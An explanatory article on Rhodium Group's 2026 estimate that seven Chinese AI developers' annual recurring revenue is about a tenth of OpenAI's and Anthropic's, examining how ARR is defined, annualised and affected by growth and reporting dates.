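# Annual recurring revenue in Rhodium Group's 2026 comparison of Chinese and US AI companies

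## What Rhodium Group compared, and what annual recurring revenue means

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) measures how fast a company is currently earning money, expressed as a yearly sum. In September 2026, the US research firm Rhodium Group used it to compare Chinese and American developers of artificial intelligence (AI). In this comparison, ARR means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Rhodium put the ARR of all of China's AI models at about $10.7 billion. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) describes this as roughly a tenth of the $105 billion that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, report between them. Neither company had yet earned its share of the $105 billion in any actual twelve-month period.

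Rhodium Group publishes research on China and on energy and climate. Its work on AI covers both policy and finance. Its *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), published the month before, compares the strengths of the United States and its allies with China's and argues that the West can keep its lead only if allies pool demand and production.

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published on 17 September 2026, includes the revenue comparison in a broader study of where the money for China's AI build-out comes from and how long it can last. Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, a partner at the firm, write that investors had closely examined how American companies pay for their data centres but had hardly looked at how Chinese companies do. They surveyed 13 Chinese companies: the internet and cloud groups Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the equipment maker Huawei, three telecom operators,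 four data-centre operators, and the AI model developers Zhipu and MiniMax. They conclude that Chinese firms rely on bank loans and share sales, and have not yet turned to the bond market as American firms have.

Low revenue is one reason the money runs short in that argument. Tian and Wright expect planned spending to reach $139 billion in 2026. If sales fall far below that, the difference has to come from elsewhere, which for the model developers mostly means shareholders. A rough figure for Chinese AI revenue is enough for this argument, but using the one-tenth ratio to measure who is ahead in technology goes beyond what Tian and Wright needed it for.

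### The figures behind the ratio

The revenue total covers a different set of companies from the 13 in the survey. It includes seven developers and uses figures from March to August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Phoenix (ifeng). 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026), an essay on the business site Huxiu, gives the two American figures and the month of the figure for Kling, the short-video company Kuaishou's video-generating model.

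| Company | Known for | ARR, $ billion | Month of the figure (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | TikTok, the Doubao chatbot | about 4.0 | July |
| Alibaba | online retail, cloud, the Qwen models | 2.4 | August |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | the GLM models | 1.6 | August |
| Moonshot AI | the Kimi models | 1.0 | between March and August |
| MiniMax | video generation, companion apps | 0.8 | between March and August |
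| DeepSeek | low-cost language models | 0.5 | between March and August |
| Kuaishou | the Kling video model | about 0.4 (remainder) | March |
| **Seven Chinese companies** | | **10.7** | |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 40 | not given |
| Anthropic | Claude | 65 | not given |
| **Two US companies** | | **105** | |

The first six Chinese figures add up to $10.3 billion. Kling's $0.4 billion is the remainder of the $10.7 billion total, so it includes any rounding error in the other six figures. That error could be considerable, since ByteDance's figure is given only as "about $4 billion." The seven Chinese companies' total is 10.2% of the two American companies' $105 billion, which is 9.8 times as large.

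ByteDance and Alibaba make up 60% of the Chinese total, and Anthropic alone makes up 62% of the American total. Anthropic was earning six times as much as all seven Chinese developers combined. It is harder to tell what ByteDance's and Alibaba's figures include than it is for a company that sells only models.

The comparison also omits large companies on both sides. Rhodium's survey of spending includes Tencent and Baidu, but its revenue total does not. The American side omits Google, which sells subscriptions to its Gemini models, as well as Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The one-tenth ratio therefore compares seven Chinese companies with two American ones. The phrase "all of China's AI models" somewhat overstates what the Chinese total covers, and a headline about Chinese and American AI revenue as a whole would misdescribe the American total too.

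Sources give two different figures for Zhipu. 凤凰网 reports $1.6 billion for August. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), a summary of a CNBC article, reports $1.8 billion and says the company disclosed that figure to investors. Finance.ua's *Усі китайські ШІ-компанії разом заробляють у 10 разів менше*, a Ukrainian summary of the same article, also attributes the $1.8 billion to Zhipu itself, but attributes the figures for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot to Rhodium.

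The most likely explanation is that Rhodium used $1.6 billion and CNBC's journalists substituted a newer figure from the company. Zhipu was growing fast enough to add $0.2 billion in a few weeks. Cheng, citing unnamed sources in *China’s Z.ai reaches USD 1 billion in ARR after 15-fold growth*, reported that its ARR had reached $1 billion in July. But none of these accounts reconciles the two figures, and the arithmetic doesn't show which one Rhodium used. If the $10.7 billion already included $1.8 billion for Zhipu, that would leave $0.2 billion for Kling, which would also be possible. The difference has little effect on the comparison, since adding the extra $0.2 billion to Rhodium's total would give $10.9 billion and a ratio of 10.4%.

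A separate estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI is almost the same. In September 2026, Epoch AI counted six Chinese companies, leaving out Kuaishou, and put their combined revenue at about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's, according to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Its figures for the six add up to $11.0 billion, or 10.5% of the American total. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two organisations have identical figures for ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so probably used much the same disclosures and press reports. They differ on Zhipu, where Epoch AI has $1.8 billion, and on DeepSeek, where it has about $1 billion, twice Rhodium's figure.

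Analysts had already used ARR to compare the two countries' AI companies in 2025, when the Chinese firm Unique Research and the consultancy Tech Buzz China ranked the world's 100 largest AI apps from private companies. The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025) reported that only four of the developers were Chinese, with an estimated $447 million of the $36.4 billion in ARR, or 1.2%, as of August that year. The difference between that 1.2% and the later 10.2% does not measure a year's progress, because the earlier list left out the apps of listed groups such as Alibaba and measured the Chinese developers as a share of the total for all 100 apps.

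### From yearly subscriptions to a month times twelve

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) originated with companies that sell software by subscription. When a company sold a program for a single payment, its sales for the year were a fair guide to its size. Annual sales are a less reliable guide for subscriptions, because a company that signs up most of its customers in November records little revenue from them that year, although they will keep paying all through the next. Managers and investors therefore began to use ARR, which is the amount that the subscriptions in force on a given day would bring in over a year if every one of them continued.

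The word "recurring" excluded fees for installation, training or custom projects, because the customer would not pay them again. It usually excluded charges that varied with use as well. ARR in this sense rises only through new subscriptions and upgrades, and falls only through cancellations and downgrades. An investor can use the cancellations to estimate how much of today's figure will remain in a year. However, accounting standards do not define ARR, so each company sets its own rules for what to include.

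Three other measures are easy to confuse with annual recurring revenue, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a small firm sells a writing tool by monthly subscription. Subscriptions brought in $100,000 last September, and the amount has risen by $10,000 every month since, reaching $210,000 this August. In August the firm also installed the tool on a bank's own computers for a one-time fee of $90,000.

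Its ARR, in the original sense, is twelve times the August subscriptions, or $2.52 million. The bank's fee plays no part.

A *run rate* is the revenue of a short period scaled up to a year, whether or not the revenue recurs. The firm's total revenue for August was $300,000, so its run rate is $3.6 million. If its subscriptions stopped growing, it would need another customer like the bank every month to earn that much in the coming year.

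*Recognised revenue* is the revenue a company records in its accounts for a past period. Accounting rules tie it to when the service is delivered, not when the customer pays, so a customer who pays $1,200 in January for a year's access adds $100 to each month's revenue. The firm's accounts for January to June, the latest half-year it has closed, show recognised revenue of $990,000.

*Trailing twelve-month revenue* is the actual revenue from the last twelve months. From September to August, the subscriptions earned $1.86 million, and the bank's fee brought the total to $1.95 million.

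So at the end of August the firm can truthfully describe itself as a $1.95 million business (trailing revenue), a $2.52 million business (ARR) or a $3.6 million business (run rate). Trailing revenue and ARR differ because of growth and the bank's fee, which only trailing revenue includes. The run rate exceeds ARR by twelve times the bank's fee.

A month's revenue times twelve is a run rate, but AI companies and their investors now commonly call it ARR. For example, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) defines a run rate as recent revenue extrapolated to a year and puts OpenAI's at over $40 billion in late August. Rhodium's comparison lists $40 billion as OpenAI's ARR. Under this looser usage, the invented firm could publish either $2.52 million or $3.6 million as its ARR, and an outsider could not tell which measure it had used.

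### Why AI investors adopted the looser version

The most obvious reason is the pace of growth. OpenAI's run rate was $13 billion in August 2025 and tripled over the next year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and You and Bye write that it more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. An investor who used Anthropic's 2025 accounts to value it in the spring of 2026 would have greatly underestimated its size.

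The way AI companies charge is another reason to multiply a month's revenue by twelve. Developers and firms that build on a model usually reach it through an API, an interface that lets their own software call the model, and they pay for what they use. Because these customers often have no yearly subscription, the original definition would leave out most of this income. Multiplying a month's bill by twelve includes it, but assumes that the customer will keep using the model as much as before.

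Investors were also paying for AI companies' prospects. Global Neighbours, which reposted a cover story from the Chinese business magazine Caixin in May 2026, describes investors as increasingly willing to value AI companies on the chance that a few winners will become the next global infrastructure, and less on current profits. The same article says Anthropic's $900 billion valuation is "anchored by" an ARR of about $45 billion. Investors who pay for prospects want the newest number available, and for a private company that publishes no regular accounts, one month's revenue may be nearly the only one. The companies have little reason to object, because as long as revenue is rising, the latest month times twelve is larger than the total for any past year and gives them milestones to announce. Chinese journalists noted, for example, that Zhipu's ARR had reportedly grown faster on the way to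 its first $1 billion than Anthropic's had at the same stage.

Zhipu is also the clearest example of readers confusing the measures. Fortune (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as $106 million. Its ARR for August 2026 was $1.6 billion, about 15 times as much. Both figures can be right, because the first is a full year's sales and the second is one month's pace, annualized, after seven months of very fast growth. *消费者新闻与商业频道：美国人工智能公司的收入是中国竞争对手的数十倍* (2026), a dispatch from the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), presented Rhodium's numbers as revenue for 2025 and gave Zhipu $1 billion for that year, nearly ten times its actual revenue. The headline also said that US companies' revenue was "dozens of times" that of their Chinese competitors, when the ratio was about ten to one.

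Zhipu's ARR in January 2026 was $74 million, according to 凤凰网, which is less than its revenue for 2025. For a company growing this fast, one month's revenue times twelve should be higher than the previous year's revenue. Either January was a poor month or, more probably, Zhipu's ARR leaves out some kinds of income that its accounts include. If it does leave them out, its figure is closer to the original meaning of ARR than one month's revenue times twelve, and may not have been calculated the same way as the figures next to it in the table.

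### Who supplied the numbers

Most readers got the definition of ARR as one month's revenue times twelve from coverage of CNBC's article. China Money Network explains that ARR annualises a company's recent monthly revenue, and Finance.ua calls it a forecast of yearly income calculated from the latest month. Neither quotes Rhodium for the wording, so it is unclear whether Tian and Wright calculated every company's figure by one rule or collected figures that companies and journalists already called ARR. The dates suggest they collected them, because analysts with monthly revenue for all seven companies would probably have used the same month for each, rather than March for Kuaishou, July for ByteDance and August for Alibaba.

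The source of the figures also varies by company. Zhipu disclosed its $1.8 billion figure itself, while its $1 billion figure for July comes from a press report citing unnamed sources. Stan describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures as what the two companies report. Reports conflict on Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek. China Money Network writes that the three reported their ARR, while Finance.ua treats the figures as Rhodium's own data. MiniMax has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, so outsiders can compare its figure with published accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek were still private. Moonshot declined to comment on Rhodium's assessments and called them market rumour and speculation, and DeepSeek did not reply. DeepSeek's $0.5 billion is probably the least certain figure in the table, because Epoch AI's estimate is double that.

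ByteDance matters more than any of these, because its $4 billion is more than a third of the Chinese total. It is also a private company, and the press accounts give no source for the figure. 张 notes that Epoch AI's estimates, the same $4 billion for ByteDance and $2.4 billion for Alibaba, mainly reflect income from selling access to models as a service and leave out some of what the two companies earn from AI.

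Errors in single figures would not change the ratio much. If Epoch AI's numbers for DeepSeek and Zhipu replace Rhodium's, and Kling stays at $0.4 billion, the Chinese total becomes $11.4 billion and the ratio 10.9%. If OpenAI's "over $40 billion" was really $42 billion, the ratio using Rhodium's own Chinese total is exactly 10%. For the ratio to reach 15%, the Chinese companies would need another $5 billion of ARR, more than ByteDance's entire figure.

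## How a month becomes a year: fast growth and the choice of period

Even if every figure in Rhodium's comparison was right for its month, the one-tenth ratio depends on how monthly revenue is annualized. Multiplying by twelve treats the chosen month as typical of a year. A company whose revenue doubles every few months has no typical month, so its ARR depends heavily on which month or week it picks.

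### What multiplying by twelve does to a growing company

If R is the revenue of the latest month, then

ARR = 12R

This formula does not include growth, so two companies with the same R have the same ARR, even if one has earned that amount every month for years and the other had almost no customers last winter.

To compare ARR with actual earnings, suppose that revenue grows by the same proportion g every month (g = 0.1 means 10%). The month before the latest one then brought in R/(1+g), the month before that R/(1+g)², and so on back to R/(1+g)¹¹. Trailing twelve-month revenue is the sum of these twelve amounts. Each amount is the one after it multiplied by 1/(1+g), so if we multiply the whole sum by 1/(1+g) and subtract the result from the original, everything cancels except the first term and one leftover at the end. This gives

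Trailing revenue = R × (1 − (1+g)⁻¹²) / (1 − (1+g)⁻¹)

If the growth continues, the next twelve months will bring in R(1+g), R(1+g)² and so on up to R(1+g)¹². The same cancellation gives

Next-year revenue = R × ((1+g)¹³ − (1+g)) / g

With no growth, both formulas become zero divided by zero, but revenue is R every month, so both sums equal 12R. The table applies the formulas to a company that earned $10 million in its latest month.

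| Monthly growth | Growth over a full year | Trailing revenue | ARR | Next-year revenue | ARR ÷ trailing revenue | Next-year revenue ÷ ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | $120 million | $120 million | $120 million | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.1-fold | $75 million | $120 million | $235 million | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 8.9-fold | $53 million | $120 million | $475 million | 2.25 | 4.0 |

A growing company's ARR is therefore higher than its revenue over the past year and, if it keeps growing, lower than its revenue over the next. At 20% growth a month, an ARR of $120 million is more than double the past year's revenue and a quarter of the next year's.

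These are realistic growth rates for the companies in the comparison. OpenAI's rise from $13 billion to $40 billion in a year is equivalent to about 10% a month. By You and Bye's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together grew at an annual pace of 7.5-fold during 2026, or about 18% a month.

Unlike the trailing figure, which is already on record, the next-year figure depends entirely on the growth assumed. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, estimated that Anthropic's revenue for the next year would be about $82 billion if its slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 continued, and about $193 billion if it grew at the slowest of eight rates measured from its accounts. If that year means the twelve months after September, the two estimates correspond, under the formula, to steady growth of about 2% and 15% a month. Anthropic's ARR at the time, about $71 billion, was compatible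 with either estimate.

### When growth cancels out of the ratio

A ratio of two ARRs is less sensitive to growth than either ARR alone. If the Chinese and American companies all grow at 10% a month, every ARR is 1.6 times trailing revenue. That factor cancels in the ratio, which is 10.2% whether it is calculated from ARR, trailing revenue or next year's revenue.

If the growth rates differ, so do the three ratios. Suppose the Chinese companies' revenue grows by 20% a month and the American companies' by 10%. Then an ARR ratio of 10.2% corresponds to a ratio of 7.2% for trailing revenue and 20.6% for next year's revenue. If the growth rates are swapped, those figures become 14.3% and 5.0%. ARR therefore makes the faster-growing side look larger relative to the other than trailing revenue does, but smaller than next year's revenue will if the growth lasts.

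The available figures only partly show whether the Chinese or American companies were growing faster. 凤凰网 reports growth since January for Zhipu and MiniMax, and You and Bye report it for the two American companies.

| Company | Starting ARR | Later ARR | Average monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $74 million, January 2026 | $1.6 billion, August 2026 | 55% |
| Anthropic | $9 billion, end of 2025 | $65 billion, end of July 2026 | 33% |
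| MiniMax | not given, January 2026 | four or five times as much, August 2026 | 22–26% |
| OpenAI | $13 billion, August 2025 | just over $40 billion, August 2026 | 10% |

The range for MiniMax comes from the Chinese phrase for "grew by about four times", which can mean either fourfold or fivefold.

ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and Kuaishou together make up almost three-quarters of the Chinese total, but each has only one figure, so their growth can't be calculated. *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？*, an essay on the Chinese business site TMTPost (钛媒体), reports that Moonshot is aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year, up from $1 billion in September, which would take growth of roughly 20 to 25% a month. But ByteDance and Alibaba make up far more of the total, so a growth rate for the Chinese side as a whole would mostly be a guess about those two.

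Zhipu's monthly growth of 55% is too fast for the formulas to be useful for prediction. If it continued for another year, Zhipu's revenue over that year would be about 45 times its August ARR, or $72 billion, which is more than Anthropic's ARR in July.

### Checking ARR against company accounts

Three of the companies have published accounts that overlap with their ARR figures, so we can check whether the two fit together.

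MiniMax recognised revenue of $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, an average of $19.4 million a month. Its ARR of $800 million implies $66.7 million a month in August. That is 3.4 times the first-half average, as 钛媒体 points out.

Steady growth doesn't explain MiniMax's figures very well, although a gap of this size is possible for a fast-growing company. Revenue would have had to grow by about 35% every month from January to August to match both the accounts and the August ARR. That would have multiplied the ARR by eight, but 凤凰网 reports only a fourfold or fivefold rise. A rise of that size at an even pace would have brought in between $150 million and $175 million in the first half, well above what MiniMax recognised.

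Most of the growth probably came after June. An ARR of $160 million to $200 million in January means monthly revenue of $13 million to $17 million, which is not far below the average for the whole first half. Alternatively, MiniMax may have calculated its January figure differently. Either way, the $800 million reflects a very recent level of sales, and only the accounts for the second half will show whether it lasted.

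The gap is wider for Zhipu. Its first-half revenue of 954 million yuan is about $142 million at the exchange rate Rhodium Group uses, or an average of $24 million a month. An ARR of $1.6 billion implies revenue of $133 million in August, 5.6 times that average.

Yet Zhipu's figures are more consistent with each other than MiniMax's. If Zhipu's ARR was $74 million in January and grew 55% a month, the company would have earned about $145 million in the first half, almost exactly the revenue it recognised. The same growth rate gives an ARR of $1.03 billion in July, close to the $1 billion Cheng's sources reported for that month. Some of this agreement may be luck. If Zhipu's ARR does leave out some of the income in its accounts, the income it counts was below the recognised total in the first half and has grown even faster since. But nothing in the accounts makes the August figure implausible.

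Zhipu's revenue for the twelve months to August was roughly $410 million, about a quarter of its ARR. This estimate adds its first-half revenue, the July and August figures and a share of its 2025 revenue.

Anthropic is the best test case because it published quarterly accounts while preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported the first-half total from the S-1, the registration statement filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before such a sale. Anthropic added third-quarter results a week later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives unaudited revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September, compared with $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier.

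Rhodium's figure for Anthropic was $65 billion, which You and Bye date to the end of July. One-twelfth of that is $5.42 billion for July. Three months at that level would have brought in $16.25 billion, only $0.7 billion less than Anthropic recognised for the quarter. Revenue therefore grew slowly after July. If g is the monthly growth from July to September, then

5.42 × (1 + (1+g) + (1+g)²) = 16.96

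and g is about 4.3%. September's revenue would then be $5.89 billion, for a run rate of $70.7 billion.

Anthropic's later filing supports this calculation. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, uses the filing to work out that the run rate was about $71 billion on 30 September. The July run rate, the quarterly accounts and the September run rate agree to within 1%, which is good evidence that the $65 billion figure was accurate when Rhodium used it.

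It also means that Anthropic's growth fell from an average of 33% a month before the end of July to about 4% a month in August and September. If growth had continued at 33%, third-quarter revenue would have been $22 billion. The 47% rise in revenue over the previous quarter makes most of this slowdown hard to see, because most of that rise came from growth before August. The second quarter's revenue corresponds to a yearly pace of $46 billion, and the July run rate was already $65 billion.

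Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of several Claude models, and mentions claims that customers normally use less in the third quarter. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and it did in October, when the run rate rose 14% to about $81 billion.

The accounts also help to settle a disagreement about July. Axios reported a late-July estimate by the investment research platform Funda that put annual recurring revenue at about $120 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together and about $71 billion for Anthropic alone. Rhodium's ratio would have been 8.9% with $120 billion as the US figure. But if Anthropic had already reached $71 billion in July and had not shrunk afterwards, it would have recognised at least $17.75 billion in the third quarter. It recognised $0.8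 billion less, so Funda's estimate for Anthropic was probably too high. Funda's implied $49 billion for OpenAI cannot be checked in the same way because OpenAI has not published quarterly accounts.

### The ratio on money already earned

These accounts allow an estimate of what the ratio would have been on trailing revenue. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists enough of Anthropic's figures to add up its revenue for the past year. Revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, with $2.55 billion in the first nine months and $2.04 billion in the last quarter. The four quarters to June 2026 come to $19.7 billion. Replacing July 2025 with July 2026 raises this to about $25 billion, so the run rate of $65 billion was 2.6 times trailing revenue. OpenAI's growth of 10% a month implies trailing revenue of about $25 billion as well. Together, the two companies had therefore earned roughly $50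 billion over the past year, compared with the $105 billion Rhodium credited to them.

The Chinese estimate is much rougher. Zhipu's trailing revenue was about $0.4 billion. If Moonshot, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Kuaishou grew by 20% a month, their combined ARR of $2.7 billion corresponds to $1.2 billion of trailing revenue. ByteDance and Alibaba had $6.4 billion of ARR, which corresponds to $4.0 billion if they grew by 10% a month and $2.8 billion if they grew by 20%. The Chinese total is then $5.6 billion or $4.4 billion, and the ratio of Chinese to American revenue is 11% or 9%. The ratio would reach 16% only if ByteDance's and Alibaba's AI income had not grown at all, which is hard to believe of any AI business in 2026. Using ARR doubled the apparent size of the American companies and had a similar effect on the Chinese ones, so the ratio changes little even though neither ARR total is close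 to a year's actual revenue.

Anthropic's accounts also show that the gap between ARR and trailing revenue can misstate current growth. In September, its run rate was still twice its trailing revenue of $35.3 billion. Under the steady-growth formula, that ratio implies growth of about 16% a month, but Anthropic was growing by about 4% a month at the time. The gap was the result of faster growth in the spring.

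### A week, four weeks or a month

The figures in the comparison are only approximately "a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve", because the companies use different periods. A shorter period gives a higher figure when revenue is rising.

MiniMax's managers told investors in August that ARR had passed $800 million, and acknowledged in later discussions that they had multiplied one August week's sales by 52, according to 钛媒体. An ARR of $800 million corresponds to about $15.4 million of actual sales in that week. Any sales from a large order, a product launch or a short promotion that week would be counted 52 times.

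Zhipu published annualized revenue figures calculated in two ways. Multiplying its August revenue by 12 gave about $1.6 billion, while multiplying its revenue from the last week of August by 52 gave more than $2 billion, at least 25% more. Given this disclosure, Rhodium very likely took its $1.6 billion from Zhipu's monthly figure. The $1.8 billion that China Money Network reports may be newer, or could be based on a period between a week and a month.

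Growth explains only part of Zhipu's 25%. The last week of August falls about twelve days after the middle of the month. At 55% a month, twelve days of growth would have raised the weekly calculation to about $1.85 billion. It exceeded $2 billion, so either Zhipu's sales growth sped up towards the end of the month or that week was unusually good, and an outsider can't tell which.

GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026) reports, citing unnamed insiders, that OpenAI multiplies its income from the past four weeks by 12. This covers 336 days and leaves out 29 days of the year. Multiplying by 13 instead would cover 364 days and raise the result by 8.3%. If OpenAI still used this method in August, that change would raise its $40 billion figure to $43.3 billion. The insiders' account is weaker evidence than a company's own filing.

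The same report gives OpenAI's figure by a third method, multiplying four weeks of revenue by twelve. In early March this came to just over $25 billion, while annualizing the most recent week, a record, would have given about $30 billion. Twelve four-week periods cover only 48 weeks, which accounts for 8 percentage points of that 20% difference. The rest arises because revenue in the latest week was about 11% above the four-week average. Also in March, OpenAI disclosed monthly revenue of $2 billion when it completed a funding round, which 钛媒体 converts to an ARR of $24 billion. A writer could have defended any of these three figures that month.

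Anthropic's definition is the most exact. In its S-1, as Ehsan describes it, the company adds two parts:

Run-rate revenue = 13 × usage charges of the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

The multipliers differ because customers pay in different ways. Usage charges build up daily, and thirteen 28-day periods make almost exactly a year. Monthly subscribers pay twelve times a year, so multiplying subscriptions by 13 would count one payment too many. A 28-day period also always contains four of each weekday, whereas calendar months vary in how many weekend days they have, when business use is likely to be lower.

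Anthropic seems to have used this definition before it filed. Willison (2026) quotes Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who gave the same two-part formula in May and attributed it to "a person familiar with the matter". The $65 billion figure for July therefore probably follows it too.

In the filing, Anthropic cautions that its run rate does not replace revenue under US accounting rules, is not a forecast, and can move up or down because of holidays. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) adds that the calculation relies on internal data that no outside party has verified. The run rate can also include payments from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage rules. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimates these customers supplied 5 to 7% of its revenue in 2026. On $65 billion, that would be $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion,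 about as much as ByteDance's entire ARR, though it is unclear how much of this Anthropic would lose by enforcing the rules.

The choice of period can change a single company's ARR by a quarter, but it moves the one-tenth ratio of Chinese to American ARR by about half a percentage point in either direction, because the companies with the most doubtful methods are small parts of the total. If MiniMax's week exceeded its month by the same 25% as Zhipu's, its ARR calculated from the month would be $640 million and the Chinese total would be $10.5 billion. If OpenAI's ARR were also $43.3 billion, the American total would be $108.3 billion and the ratio 9.7%. Changing only Zhipu's ARR, by calculating it from the company's last week, gives a Chinese total of $11.1 billion and a ratio of 10.6%.

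### Figures from March to August

The Chinese figures have dates ranging from March to August, which also affects the ratio. The American total mixes dates too, since Anthropic's figure is from the end of July and OpenAI's is from late August.

An old figure understates a growing company's current revenue. A five-month-old figure is 38% too low if revenue grows 10% a month, and 60% too low if it grows 20%. Kuaishou's $0.4 billion from March would have become $0.6 billion by August at 10% monthly growth and $1.0 billion at 20%. At the fastest-growing companies, a delay of two weeks can matter. In early March, GMT8 Press reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion, 36% more than two weeks earlier.

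On 24 September, a week after Rhodium published its estimate of $0.5 billion for DeepSeek, The Information, a US technology news site, reported that the company's latest annualised revenue was about $1 billion, according to 钛媒体. DeepSeek almost certainly did not double its sales in a week, so Rhodium's figure was probably from the spring or early summer, or one of the two estimates was wrong. Epoch AI's separate estimate of about $1 billion in September makes the higher figure more credible, though Epoch AI and The Information may have relied on the same sources.

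The end of August is the best common date for the comparison because most of the figures date from around then. Raising Anthropic's July figure by the 4.3% monthly growth calculated from its accounts gives about $68 billion. OpenAI was at $40 billion, so the American total was about $108 billion. Rhodium's Chinese total is 9.9% of that. With DeepSeek at $1 billion, the ratio is 10.4%. If ByteDance and Kuaishou also grew by 10% a month after the dates of their figures, the Chinese total becomes $11.8 billion and the ratio 11%. Matching the dates raises the ratio slightly because the out-of-date figures were mostly Chinese.

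### The newest figures

By November the figure for Anthropic was out of date as well. On 10 November, EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) still put OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined $105 billion in its comparison with the Chinese companies. A few hours later, Anthropic filed a run rate of about $81 billion as of 31 October. 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) confirms that this was $10 billion more than at the end of September. Anthropic had added $16 billion to its run rate in the three months since July, about one and a half times the combined ARR of all seven Chinese companies.

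The table replaces each of Rhodium's figures with the newest one available.

| Company | Rhodium's figure, $ billion | Newest figure, $ billion | Date of the newest figure (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 | 4.0 | July |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | 2.4 | August |
| Zhipu | 1.6 | 1.8 | reported in mid-September |
| Moonshot AI | 1.0 | 1.0 | reported in late September |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | 0.8 | one week in August |
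| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 1.0 | reported on 24 September |
| Kuaishou | 0.4 | 0.4 | March |
| **Seven Chinese companies** | **10.7** | **11.4** | |
| OpenAI | 40 | 40 | late August |
| Anthropic | 65 | 81 | 31 October |
| **Two US companies** | **105** | **121** | |
| **Ratio** | **10.2%** | **9.4%** | |

The fall in the last row comes from comparing a figure for Anthropic at the end of October with Chinese figures that are between one and seven months older, so it is not evidence that the Chinese companies fell behind in the autumn. With the September figure for Anthropic, $71 billion, the same Chinese total gives 10.3%.

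OpenAI's figure is out of date too. Its run rate was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and grew by about 8% a month up to August. At that pace it would have reached about $47 billion by the end of October. A forecast that the Financial Times obtained in September suggests somewhat slower growth. According to 钛媒体, it put OpenAI's 2026 revenue at $36 billion. Interpolating between OpenAI's published run rates gives revenue of $21 billion to $22 billion for January to August. The rest of the forecast revenue implies an average annualized rate of $41 billion to $46 billion for the last four months. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably had a combined run rate of $121 billion to $128 billion at the end of October.

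The Chinese companies would have needed a total of $12.3 billion to $13.1 billion to keep the ratio at 10.2% until then. That is 8% to 15% more than the total of the newest figures in the table, most of which were at least two months old by the end of October. If only Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax grew, by 20% a month for two months, the total would be $13.0 billion and the ratio between 10.1% and 10.7%. Zhipu and MiniMax had been growing faster than that up to August. The ratio could have fallen below 10% if growth at those three companies slowed sharply, or risen well above 10% if ByteDance grew faster.

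## One-off contracts and pay-as-you-go use: how much of the revenue recurs

Growth makes ARR too low as a forecast of the coming year's revenue, but one-off revenue makes it too high. Multiplying a month's revenue by twelve assumes that existing customers will keep paying the same amounts or that new customers will make up any shortfall. This is fairly safe to assume for a yearly subscription and clearly wrong for a one-time installation. Most of the revenue in Rhodium's comparison, however, comes from customers who pay for each use of a model and can use it less the next month.

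### A one-off contract in the measured month

Suppose an AI company earns $5 million from its API in August and another $10 million for installing its model on a bank's own computers. Its ARR depends on how it counts the bank's payment.

| Treatment of the $10 million | Added to ARR | The company's ARR |
|---|---|---|
| Counted in full in August | $120 million | $180 million |
| Spread over a year | $10 million | $70 million |
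| Left out | nothing | $60 million |

If API sales stay level and no other bank places an order, the company will earn $60 million over the next year. If it counted the payment in full, its ARR would drop from $180 million to $60 million in September, even though it had lost no customers.

If a company records a contract worth C evenly over n months, and ARR is based on one of those months, the contract adds 12C/n to ARR. A contract recorded over twelve months adds its full price, and one recorded over three months adds four times its price. If ARR is based on a single annualized week, as MiniMax's is, a contract recorded entirely in that week adds 52 times its price.

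Few of the companies have explained how they treat such contracts.

| Company | Known basis of the ARR figure | One-off work |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | API platform | left out |
| Anthropic | 28 days of usage charges times 13, plus monthly subscriptions times 12 | left out |
| ByteDance, Alibaba | mainly sales of access to models | probably left out |
| OpenAI | four weeks' income times 12, according to unnamed insiders | undisclosed |
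| MiniMax | one week's revenue times 52 | undisclosed |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek, Kuaishou | undisclosed | undisclosed |

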